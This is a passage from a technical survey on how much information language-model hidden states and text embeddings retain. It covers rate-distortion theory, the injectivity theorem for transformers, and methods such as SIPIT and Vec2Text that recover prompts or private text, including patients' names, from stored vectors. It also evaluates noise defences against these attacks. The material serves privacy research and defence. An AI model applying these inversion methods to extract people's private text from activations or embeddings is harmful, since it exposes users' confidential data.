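| 98.09% | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 99.08% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 99.54% | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 99.99% | under 0.01 | 0.26 |
| All vectors set to zero | 0 | 0.21 |

Accuracy barely changes until the code is about a fiftieth of its original size, then collapses. The vectors change a great deal well before that, because compression reduces their smooth range of values to a few discrete levels, and the squared error is substantial. The scores GPT-4 gave to open-ended video summaries also held steady and then collapsed. Heidari and colleagues conclude that designers should evaluate such codecs by task results instead of distortion.

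The compression also weakened or removed many low-variance directions. This made the compression fail in the two-coordinate example but did little visible harm here, so variance alone doesn't determine whether a direction matters. But accuracy is a coarse measure of behaviour. A gap of 0.02 is two questions out of 100, and two runs can have the same total while getting different questions right. The study doesn't report KL divergence, which would show changes in the model's probabilities even when its chosen answer stays the same. It also covers only one model.

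### A bottleneck inside language models

A language model's natural target is the text that comes next, which it is trained to predict. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that neural networks learn in two phases. In the fitting phase their internal representations gain information about the target, and in the compression phase they lose information about the input that doesn't help to predict it. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues looked for both phases in language models in *Learning is Forgetting* (ICLR 2026). With X as the preceding text, Y as the following text and Z as the activation, they call I(X; Z) complexity and I(Z; Y) expressivity. They measure how well a model compresses by dividing expressivity by complexity, and they call this ratio optimality.

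Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large model. The researchers estimated them as follows:

1. Scale every activation to length 1 and choose 100 random directions in the same space.
2. Divide each activation among the 100 directions, with the largest shares going to those at the smallest angle to it.
3. Average the shares over all positions in the text. The entropy of the result measures how widely the activations spread.
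4. Do the same for each group of activations that share a current token, and subtract the groups' average entropy. The difference estimates how much an activation reveals about its token.

The results were averaged over layers. Activations were grouped by two, three or four tokens for longer contexts, and the tokens that follow were used for expressivity.

The model OLMo2 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, followed the predicted path on 10,000 samples of web text. Its expressivity rose first, and its complexity then fell at about the time its prediction error began to level off. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same, but the 1-billion-parameter version never went through the second phase and drifted slowly away from the optimum.

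Conklin and colleagues also compared measurements of 47 finished models with the models' average results on six benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.52 for optimality, −0.38 for complexity and 0.08 for expressivity, so the better models tended to keep less information about individual tokens. The strongest correlation, 0.76, was for preference information, which is how much information the activations contain about whether human raters preferred or rejected an answer. Optimality did not predict results on the one instruction-following benchmark (0.07), but preference information did (0.39). The 47 models are not independent, because they come from only six families, and the correlations do not show that better compression causes better performance.

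The theory is disputed. As Conklin and colleagues acknowledge, Saxe and colleagues (2019) argued that the compression phase can depend on the type of nonlinearity in a network, and Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) that a network can generalise without compressing. The estimates are also limited because they describe the entropy of a particular sample, not of the model's full range of activations, and ignore each vector's length. Four-token contexts are so rare in the sample that some models appear to cross an absolute bound.

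The bound used to score optimality is also loose. The true bound was intractable to compute for large vocabularies, so the researchers used the line where expressivity equals complexity. In the two-coordinate example, the best code that keeps everything about the next word has a complexity of 1 bit and an expressivity of 0.53. Its optimality score would be 0.53, even though no code with that expressivity has a lower complexity. A score below 1 may therefore reflect unpredictable text rather than wasted information.

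A model can retain its input even as its measured complexity falls. The measure sorts activations by their angles to 100 directions, so it misses fine differences between them. If the map from text to activations is injective, the exact activation still determines the text, no matter how tightly the activations cluster.

### Realism and invented detail

*Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) adds a realism constraint to rate-distortion theory. Its rate-distortion-perception function gives the smallest I(X; X̂) for which the average distortion is at most D and the distance between the distributions of reconstructions and originals is at most P. When P is zero, the two distributions must match, so realism is perfect. Lowering P generally means more bits, more distortion or both.

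The conflict is plainest when the code has no bits at all. Suppose the source is Gaussian with variance σ². A decoder that always outputs the mean has an average squared error of σ² and an FVE of 0, but its outputs are all the same and look nothing like the source. A decoder that outputs a random draw from the source's distribution is perfectly realistic. Its draw has nothing to do with the original, so their variances add:

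average of (X − X̂)² = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

The FVE is −1. The output looks right in every statistical respect and contains no information about the original.

The penalty shrinks as the code grows. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, give a formula for the Gaussian case that, for perfect realism, simplifies to

D = 2σ² × (1 − √(1 − 2^(−2R)))

At one bit per number, the smallest possible error with perfect realism is 0.268σ², slightly more than the 0.25σ² possible without it. The best ordinary reconstructions vary too little, and the decoder can correct this by moving them about 15% further from the mean. The formula requires only that each number has the right distribution on its own. If whole sequences must have the right distribution, and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, perfect realism exactly doubles the smallest possible error at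 every rate. The decoder can achieve this doubled error by drawing at random from the originals that are consistent with the code. Blau and Michaeli had already proved that perfect realism never has to more than double the smallest possible error.

Realism can also change which directions get bits. Chen and Khisti report that when the realism constraint is active in the vector version of their formula, every direction gets some bits, unlike in reverse water-filling. A realistic decoder must produce output with the right variance in each direction, and even a tiny code greatly reduces the error of that output. A tenth of a bit cuts the error from 2σ² to 1.28σ² for a perfectly realistic decoder, but only from σ² to 0.87σ² for an ordinary one.

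Blau and Michaeli trained 98 pairs of encoders and decoders on handwritten digits, varying the rate and the weight on realism. At two bits per image, there are only four codewords for ten digits. The decoders trained for realism still produced convincing digits, all different from one another, because they used random noise to supply the variety, but most of these digits did not match the one in the original image.

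A decoder can make its output more realistic, but it can't restore information the encoder discarded. Nguyen (2025), in *Universal Representations for Classification-enhanced Lossy Compression*, found evidence of this on the same kind of images, compressed to 4.75 bits each. With a fixed encoder, new decoders could cover the whole range between low distortion and high realism almost as well as systems trained from scratch for each balance. When the goal was to balance distortion against classifying the digit correctly, reusing one encoder notably increased distortion.

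The same thing can happen to the two-coordinate model. Suppose the code keeps only the wide coordinate, and a realistic decoder fills in the narrow one with +1 or −1 at random. The result looks like a genuine activation, and the model again gives one word a probability of 0.9, but half the time it is the wrong word. Compared with filling in 0, this raises the average squared error in the narrow coordinate from 1 to 2, and the average KL divergence from 0.53 bits to 1.27. Nothing in the reconstruction shows which values the decoder filled in. A fluent text description of an activation can also contain made-up details that readers can't tell from the real ones.

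## Whether a language model's hidden states preserve its input

A compressed hidden state, or activation, can preserve no more of the text than the original hidden state does. A transformer may already lose some of its input before any compression is applied, because the operations that produce its hidden states discard information when considered individually. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and rescales the result, so it gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13). Attention, which moves information between positions, takes weighted averages, and different sets of numbers can have the same average.

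In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at the last position is therefore the only one that can reflect the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it.

### The injectivity theorem

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that a decoder-only model as a whole keeps different prompts apart. With probability one, no two prompts produce exactly the same vector at the last position. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and parameters that are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and then trained for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

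The proof fixes two prompts and treats the parameters as the variables. Let h be the squared distance between the prompts' last vectors, which is zero exactly where the prompts collide. The first premise is that h is real-analytic, meaning that near any parameter setting it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, as are their sums, products and compositions, and their quotients if the divisor is never zero. A transformer with smooth activation functions is built entirely from these. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation, but designers add a small positive constant to keep the divisor above zero.

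A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. For example, θ² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a random draw from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly either number. The proof needs this property, which a function with a kink can lack. For example, max(0, θ), which many older networks use, is zero for every θ that is zero or negative.

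To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different last vectors. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, one can switch off the layers, so that the last vector is just a token vector plus a position vector, and choose those vectors so that the two sums differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, one can set an attention head to copy information from the first mismatch to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so their collision sets together still have no volume.

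This step can fail for some designs. The proof assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position, but many current models instead use rotary encoding, which changes how strongly positions attend to one another and adds nothing to the vectors they exchange. If such a model has no marker at the start of the prompt, the prompts "a" and "a a" produce the same last vector whatever the parameters are, because every weighted average is an average of identical vectors. A fixed start marker, which many models use, removes this collision by adding a different vector to the average. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) states the general result that, at each layer, either some pair of prompts collides for every setting of the parameters, or almost no setting produces any collision.

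The last premise concerns training, where each gradient step moves every setting of the parameters to a new one. A step would break injectivity if it mapped a region with volume onto the collision set. The factor by which a step scales small volumes is a determinant, which is also real-analytic and is nonzero for at least one setting, so it is zero only on a set without volume. The parameters therefore still have a continuous distribution after a step, and their chance of lying in the collision set is still zero. The same argument applies to every step, whatever batches of data the trainer uses.

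Von Strauss extends the result to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but points out that it does not cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates. Developers of large models commonly use both.

### Recovering the text token by token

The theorem shows that an inverse exists but does not provide one. Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the input using the model and its hidden states at every position of one layer. It relies on the fact that the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position.

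Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the unknown prompt is "a b".

1. Run the model on a, b and c separately, and compare each result with the observed state at position 1. Only a matches.
2. Run it on "a a", "a b" and "a c", and compare each result with the observed state at position 2. Only "a b" matches.

This takes at most six trials, three per position. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V trials, where V is the size of the vocabulary. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that is about a million trials, compared with roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

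The method also tolerates some noise. For a given prefix, let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce. If the observed state is off by less than Δ/2, the correct token's state is still the nearest one. With Δ = 0.1, for example, an error of 0.04 leaves the correct token's state 0.04 away and every other candidate's state at least 0.06 away.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts exactly. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens. Recovery took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour when the algorithm tried tokens in random order.

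Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on the same model. SIPIT tests real tokens throughout, while their method first adjusts a continuous vector until the model's output matches the observed state. It then tests the tokens nearest to that vector in order and keeps the first that reproduces the state. With 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the method recovered 66.9% of 10-token web prompts exactly. Doubling the steps raised this to about 84%, and also allowing 10,000 candidates, a fifth of the vocabulary, raised it to 97.5%. Most failures were common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others, while content words were recovered almost perfectly.

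SIPIT still did better, with 100% recovery on the same kind of prompts, and was at least 27 times faster. But Słowikowski and Majewski also showed that an attacker can tell whether a recovery has worked without seeing the original text. If the recovered tokens are right, feeding them back through the model reproduces the observed states almost perfectly. If there is an error, the mismatch accumulated by the end of the prompt is about ten orders of magnitude larger.

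All these recoveries used the states at every position, which makes the task much easier. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes 17 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the state at its position has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. The states are nearly 4,000 times larger than the text they encode, so recovering the text from them does not show that the model compresses it well.

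Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery of the prompt from the last state alone to future work, but some later papers overlook this. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026), for example, describes SIPIT as reconstructing a prompt from its last state. Nikolaou and colleagues also argue that stored hidden states are in effect the user's text and deserve the same legal protection. Their experiments support this argument for a service that sends the states at every position from one machine to another, but not yet for a database that keeps one vector per document.

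### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. No pair in any model came within the collision threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. Von Strauss found in similar models that vectors grow longer with depth and that the separation stays roughly constant after correcting for length, so the increase does not mean that later layers separate prompts better.

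A second test used the ten prompts whose last vectors were closest to another prompt's. The researchers appended every token in the vocabulary to each of them and compared the resulting last vectors. For Gemma3-1B this made about 343 billion pairs, and again none collided.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. A 64-bit hash, a short scrambled label computed from a text, would very probably pass the first test too, since the chance that any of 5 billion pairs of texts would share a hash is less than one in a billion. Yet a hash keeps almost none of a text's content. The second test compares prompts that differ only in their last token, whose vector enters the last position directly. Changing a single word thousands of tokens earlier would be a harder test.

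### When the numbers are rounded

The theorem treats parameters and states as exact real numbers, but computers store them in a fixed number of bits. A last state of 65,536 bits can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of 128,256, each token adds 16.97 bits to the number of possible prompts, so prompts of more than about 3,860 tokens outnumber the states. Some of them must therefore produce the same last state, by the counting argument that rules out a universal compressor. This is a rough calculation, not a published result. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts more than thirty times that long.

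Most of those prompts are gibberish, and there are far fewer plausible texts. At the rate that Tan and colleagues' best model achieved on English fiction, a four-character token takes about 3 bits, so plausible texts would begin to outnumber the possible states at around 22,000 tokens, still well within the model's limit. This count applies only to the last state. A reader who has the states at every position gets another 65,536 bits with each new token.

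Rounding can make the vectors of different prompts identical even when there are far more possible vectors than prompts. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that the last-token vectors of certain different sequences can become arbitrarily close. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem because the vectors can still differ, but low-precision numbers can remove that difference. Suppose an attention head averages equally over 1,000 positions that each contribute 1. Changing one token so that it contributes 2 moves the average from 1 to 1.001. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has no value between 1 and 1 + 1/128, so it rounds 1.001 to 1. The change would not reach later layers through that head, though it might still reach them by another route.

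Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory, and it can apply to a model's weights or its activations. Quantizing the weights changes the function the model computes, but its activations can still take finely spaced values. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. The smallest distances between final states were 1.5 to 5.2 times larger than at full precision, but this doesn't show better separation because the distances weren't corrected for the vectors' length. With 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts on both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

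Quantizing activations is a more direct threat because it rounds the state itself, which can merge two nearby states. Von Strauss tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at full precision or at 8 bits per number, but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. These collisions occurred because the model placed some prompts closer together than the rounding could distinguish, even though 4 bits for each of 4,096 numbers allow 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ different states, far more than the number of prompts in the sample. Von Strauss also measured how far the state moves for each token that differs between two prompts. For the hardest pairs, this distance shrank as prompts got longer.

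### Recovery from the last state alone

The output of an injective map has H(X) bits of mutual information with its input X, the most possible. But a difference in the tenth decimal place can contribute as much to mutual information as a large one, and a practical decoder may be unable to use such a small difference. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger argues that injectivity on a finite collection of texts is almost guaranteed for such high-dimensional outputs. The paper therefore uses a practical definition of invertibility that limits the search for an inverse to about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor.

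To measure this, Badger froze several models and, for each one, trained a decoder network to rebuild the text from the last token's final-layer state. The table gives the share of tokens that each decoder got right on web text that was not in its training data.

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
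| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

The figures for 512 tokens are close to those from an untrained network. In a separate comparison with small transformers, decoders recovered 5.0% of tokens from a model trained to predict the next token and 4.7% from an untrained one. Accuracy also depends on how predictable the text is. On mathematical web pages, which vary less, the decoder for BERT recovered 72.3% of tokens at length 16 and 9.6% at length 512.

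Badger attributes the low figures to the training objective. Predicting the next token usually requires only a few earlier tokens, so training does little to reward keeping the rest in the hidden state. A transformer can also attend to the states of earlier positions. Networks of similar size that Badger trained to reproduce their input kept far more of it, so the width of the vector is not the main obstacle.

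Bell found the same contrast on GPT-2 Small. A decoder with 57 million parameters, trained on 500,000 examples, recovered 7.8% of tokens from a single state and did not recover any prompt exactly. A decoder of almost the same design that received the states at every position recovered 94% of 32-token prompts exactly. The last state may still contain the information, and a better decoder might find it, but these failures show that the theorem is a poor guide to what someone can read from one vector today.

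### Hiding the input with noise

If a state identifies its prompt through fine differences, a little noise might hide the prompt without changing the model's predictions. Bell tested this by adding Gaussian noise to the last state at one layer, in 1,536 combinations of model, layer, noise strength and noise shape. Bell measured usefulness as the share of cases in which the model's top prediction stayed the same, and measured privacy by having an attacker try to pick out the true prompt from a list of about 50,000. The attacker knew the shape of the noise and gave less weight to the noisier directions.

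None of the 1,536 combinations preserved at least half of the predictions while limiting the attacker's success to half or less. There were still none when the first requirement was lowered to a fifth of predictions. At a tenth, three combinations qualified, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

Testing only an attacker who ignored the shape of the noise would have given a different answer. On Mistral-7B, Bell confined the noise to 128 directions chosen to confuse the attacker while harming the predictions as little as possible. An attacker who ignored the shape of this noise found the prompt only 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other noise that harmed the predictions equally. An attacker who discounted those 128 directions found the prompt every time.

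Only adding more noise to the coordinates that affect predictions least defeated the attackers at every layer tested, but the noise had to be so strong that it also ruined the predictions. Against the decoder that saw every position, this noise cut exact recovery from 94% to zero, while equal noise in every coordinate left it at 22.6%.

The study covers only Gaussian noise, and picking a prompt from a list is easier than reconstructing it without one. A different network can also avoid the trade-off. Bell trained small transformers in which a narrow stream alone produces the predictions and a wide stream holds other information. Noise could then hide the prompt while leaving the predictions moderately useful, but the prediction error was at least 1.57 nats per token higher than that of an ordinary model of the same size.

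Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, measured the redundancy in a network's features, their term for activations. They added noise to the features of 64 texts, then searched for the input whose features best matched the noisy ones. In the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m, they recovered the text almost perfectly even when the noisy features had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals, so the same text can be recovered from many different vectors.

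Recovery from GPT-2 was still far above chance but much weaker, perhaps partly because the search optimises continuous values. On clean GPT-2 states, Słowikowski and Majewski's continuous search also missed prompts that SIPIT recovered.

### Information present and information used

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the last state still contains the information about the prompt that a method fails to find there. This follows in exact arithmetic, but it does not show that the model uses the information a method does find.

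A state that determines the text also determines everything that can be computed from the text, such as whether it contains an even number of e's. A powerful enough decoder could extract that fact from the state even if nothing in the model depends on it. The theorem also holds before training, so even a randomly initialized network's states identify its prompts. In the two-coordinate model that illustrated the limits of squared error, the wide coordinate could encode the whole prompt in its decimal digits even though the later layers don't use that coordinate.

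Under some definitions of "representation", a text can count as represented in a hidden state even if no later layer could extract it. Onoo and colleagues say that a feature represents a signal if a chosen readout procedure returns that signal from it, whatever input caused the feature. This definition can describe a misperception, as when someone sees a rope and reports a snake. But in their experiments, the readout is a search that the researchers run from outside the network.

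To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its hidden state and watch the output. Bell identified the 128 directions in which small changes to the state most affected prediction error, then removed them. The predictions of Mistral-7B barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.06 nats. Keeping only those directions ruined the predictions of Mistral-7B and two larger models, with divergences of 5 to 10 nats. So Mistral-7B relied heavily on information outside the directions that looked most important. In GPT-2 the pattern was reversed. These results call for caution, partly because removing a direction is a large change, while Bell chose the directions by the effects of small ones. For the larger models, the chosen directions also varied with the sample of text.

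Even an intervention can mislead if the experimenter has too much freedom in interpreting the state. Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The experimenter maps the network's states to the algorithm's variables, replaces one variable's value with its value from another input, and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits any network perfectly under mild conditions, one of which is that every layer is injective. A complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself, much as a decoder with a stored library can print a novel from a twenty-bit code. In their experiments, random untrained networks passed such tests almost perfectly, even on inputs that the researchers had not used to fit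 the map.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to carry out most algorithms themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. A linear map is therefore a reasonable first test of whether a model uses a piece of information, but a negative result does not rule out that the model stores it another way.

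## How much text a few vectors can hold

A vector can hold far more text when an encoder is trained to store it there than when the vector is the last hidden state of a next-token predictor. Badger's decoders recovered only about 5% of a 512-token text from such a hidden state. The text autoencoders in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* compress a whole passage into one vector. With a vector of 1,024 numbers, the best of them got 99.6% of tokens right on 256-token passages and 91.8% on 512-token passages.

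A vector that long has room for a trivial code that stores each token in its own number. Such a code would work as well on random tokens as on English. The autoencoders did much worse on random tokens, and training them on random tokens made no progress, so their code depends on the regularities of real text. The recovery rate also depends on the decoder, so it is a lower bound on what a vector holds. When Badger froze an encoder and trained a new decoder for it, the new decoder got only 77.0% of tokens right at 512 tokens.

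### A paragraph in one vector

Meta's SONAR (2023) is the largest text autoencoder in the online survey *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*. It encodes up to 512 tokens as 1,024 numbers. Meta trained it to reproduce and translate text, and to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, which favours meaning over exact wording.

The survey tests SONAR on paragraphs from the survey itself. One says that a user can encode a text in French and decode it in English. The decoded version repeats most of it word for word but swaps the two languages. A score based on shared words would barely drop, though the swap reverses the claim. A smaller autoencoder does worse, turning "dimension 1024" into "1025 pixels" and the name of a model into "TomatoBox".

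The survey's author also added random noise to SONAR's vectors, and decoding began to fail when the noise was about half as long as the vector. Noise of that size has a quarter of the signal's variance. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then gives a limit of ½ log₂(1 + 4) = 1.16 bits per number, or about 1,190 bits for the whole vector. The passages that could still be decoded at that noise level therefore needed no more than that, while the vector's 1,024 numbers take up 16,384 bits at 16 bits each. This is a rough estimate from an informal test, and the breaking point varied a lot with the text.

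### Recovering text from search embeddings

Many search systems store each document as an embedding, a single vector computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. These embedding models have no decoder. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built one, called Vec2Text. It needs the target vector, a collection of other texts with their embeddings for training, and permission to run new texts through the embedding model. It works as follows:

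1. One network turns the target vector into a first guess at the text.
2. The embedding model turns the guess into a vector.
3. A second network receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times.

The strongest version uses beam search, which in each round keeps several candidate texts whose vectors are closest to the target. The table shows the share of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly from the vectors of two embedding models, GTR-base (768 numbers per vector) and OpenAI's ada-002 (1,536 numbers per vector).

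| Corrections | GTR-base, 32 tokens | ada-002, about 32 tokens | ada-002, about 81 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 40.2% | 15.0% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 40.6% | 14.8% | 3.4% |
| 50 with beam search | 92.0% | 60.9% | 8.0% |

The reconstructions in the last row had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Even so, only 8% of the texts at 81 tokens were recovered exactly, although most of the words were right, with a word-overlap score of 84 out of 100. On 32-token clinical notes, Vec2Text recovered 26% exactly but 89% of the patients' full names, so a low exact-match rate gives little assurance of privacy.

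Morris and colleagues also tried adding noise to hide the text. At one noise level, search quality fell by only 2%, while the reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value. They recommend this defense only against naive attacks. Similarly, the noise Bell added to hidden states failed against attackers who accounted for its shape.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same kind of decoder for newer commercial embeddings. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, at most five corrections and no beam search. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, exact recovery ignoring capitalization ranged from 9.8% for code snippets to 47.4% for health questions and instructions, with Wikipedia at 14.4%. Many health questions follow a template such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a decoder could fill in from its knowledge of common phrases. They did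 not run the decoder with a missing or mismatched embedding, so we can't tell from their results how much of the recovered text came from the vector and how much the decoder guessed.

### Searching for a vector that works

Vec2Text takes the encoder as given and searches for the text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) instead use an ordinary language model with frozen parameters as the decoder, and for each text they search for a vector that makes the model produce it.

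The search starts from a random vector, placed before the text as if it were the first token. Given the vector and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to the next token. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector to make the correct tokens more probable. The vector produced after up to 5,000 steps is the code. The table gives the longest texts for which the model's top prediction was right in at least 99% of positions.

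| Model | Book text, tokens | Random words, tokens | Information gain on books, bits | Information gain on random words, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

Llama-3.1-8B could store almost exactly twice as much book text as random words. The last two columns show why. Information gain is the fall in the text's total cross-entropy when the model has the vector:

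information gain = cross-entropy without the vector − cross-entropy with it

For the Llama models, this gain is nearly the same for both kinds of text. A vector can supply a roughly fixed number of bits, so the length of text it can hold depends on how many bits each token needs. After "once upon a", a language model already gives "time" a high probability, so the vector has to add almost nothing, whereas in a string of random words it has to supply most of the information about each next word. Arithmetic coding is similar in that a model predicts each token and the code supplies the information needed to correct the prediction.

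Part of the information needed to reproduce the novel is therefore in the decoder, as with the library that prints a book from its shelf number. But this decoder holds general knowledge of English rather than the text itself. The results were almost identical on fan fiction published after October 2024, which could not have been in the models' training data.

The decoder also limits how many bits a vector can supply. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both take vectors of 2,048 numbers, yet the Llama model gets nearly three times as many bits from one. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Progressive Cramming* by removing models' later layers and briefly retraining them. Qwen3-8B reproduced 119 tokens from one vector with only its first layer, 625 with eight layers and 774 with all 36. Using more vectors also increases how much text can be reproduced. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced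 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, slightly less than 16 times its limit for one.

### Bits available and bits used

An input vector for Llama-3.1-8B takes up 65,536 bits, the same as one of its hidden states, and an information gain of 4,866 bits is 7.4% of that. Kuratov and colleagues calculate utilisation from tokens instead. At 17 bits per token, the vector could encode about 3,860 tokens. Adding the vector increased the model's correct predictions by 1,094 on average, which is 28% of that maximum. This percentage is higher because it counts every token as 17 bits, though most tokens in a book can be encoded in far fewer.

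The method doesn't save disk space. The vector takes up 8,192 bytes, and Kuratov and colleagues report that the plain text is about 0.8 times as large. Arithmetic coding with the much smaller Pythia-160M shrinks book text to about a seventh of its size. With Llama-3.1-8B as the predictor, arithmetic coding would need little more than the text's cross-entropy, which is roughly 4,900 bits, or a thirteenth of the vector's size. The paper's 1,568-fold compression is a ratio of vector counts, since a transformer normally takes in one vector per token. Using fewer vectors reduces computation, which is the aim of most of this research.

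Some of the capacity is unused because many different vectors can produce the same text. Searches for the same text from different starting points often ended at vectors no more alike than vectors for different texts. If a million vectors all produce one text, about 20 bits of the vector's capacity don't help distinguish that text from others.

The headline figure also depends on a lenient test. Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy with the correct text supplied up to each position, so one mistake could not affect the next prediction. Someone who has only the vector must let the model continue from its own output. Tarasov and colleagues found that the few remaining errors cluster at the first two tokens, where they affect the most later text. In one set of runs on Llama models, accuracy was about 99% with the correct text supplied, but less than 1% when the model continued from its own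 output.

They therefore lengthened the text one token at a time and stopped when the search could no longer achieve perfect recovery. By this stricter standard, one vector for Llama-3.1-8B held 1,438 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 380 across texts. The main result still holds, though at a somewhat shorter length. A variant that restricted the search to fewer dimensions reached 1,697 tokens, which suggests that better searches could raise the limit.

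In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) made the decoder produce the entire text in one pass, without using any of its own output as input. Their models could generate only one token from a single learned vector, but hundreds from two properly arranged vectors, about half as many as token-by-token decoding allows. Texts the model had generated itself were no easier to store than other texts.

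### A code that exists and a code one can find

These searches show that a suitable vector exists, but finding it can take 10 to 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor for one long text, far more computation than reading the text. A practical system needs an encoder that produces the vector in a single pass, as SONAR does.

One experiment by Tarasov and colleagues indicates how hard that may be. They looked for 256 directions that might be combined to form the vectors for many texts, so that an encoder would only have to choose 256 numbers. When they fitted the directions to 50 texts together with each text's own numbers, SmolLM2-1.7B could reproduce 742 tokens per text. When they kept those directions and searched for the vectors of 50 new texts, it could reproduce only 8.7 tokens per text, so the directions were almost useless for texts they hadn't been fitted to. *On the Semantic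 and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) raises the possibility that a separate model could learn to predict the two vectors used for one-pass generation.

Trained encoders for language model prompts use more vectors. Kuratov and colleagues put the usual limit for lossless recovery at about ten tokens per vector, less than a hundredth of what their own search achieved. Liu and Qiu (2025) have since raised it somewhat in *Context Cascade Compression*. In their system, C3, a small language model turns the text into a few vectors and a larger one reconstructs the text from them. They report 98.4% precision with 64 vectors for passages of 1,200 to 1,300 tokens, or nearly 20 tokens per vector. If precision is measured per token, about 20 tokens in each passage would still be wrong.

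### Text stored as an image

Another kind of encoder works on an image of the text. Wei, Sun and Li (2025) proposed in *DeepSeek-OCR* that models could store long documents or old parts of a conversation this way. Their encoder divides a page image into patches and merges them into far fewer vectors, called vision tokens. A 512 by 512 pixel image becomes 64 vision tokens, and a 640 by 640 image becomes 100. A language model with 3 billion parameters then transcribes the page from these tokens.

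They tested the system on 100 English pages. Each ratio is the number of text tokens per vision token.

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Ratio with 64 | Precision with 64 | Ratio with 100 | Precision with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 10.5 | 96.5% | 6.7 | 98.5% |
| 700–800 | 28 | 11.8 | 93.8% | 7.5 | 97.3% |
| 800–900 | 28 | 13.2 | 83.8% | 8.5 | 96.8% |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 15.1 | 85.9% | 9.7 | 96.8% |
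| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 16.5 | 79.3% | 10.6 | 91.5% |
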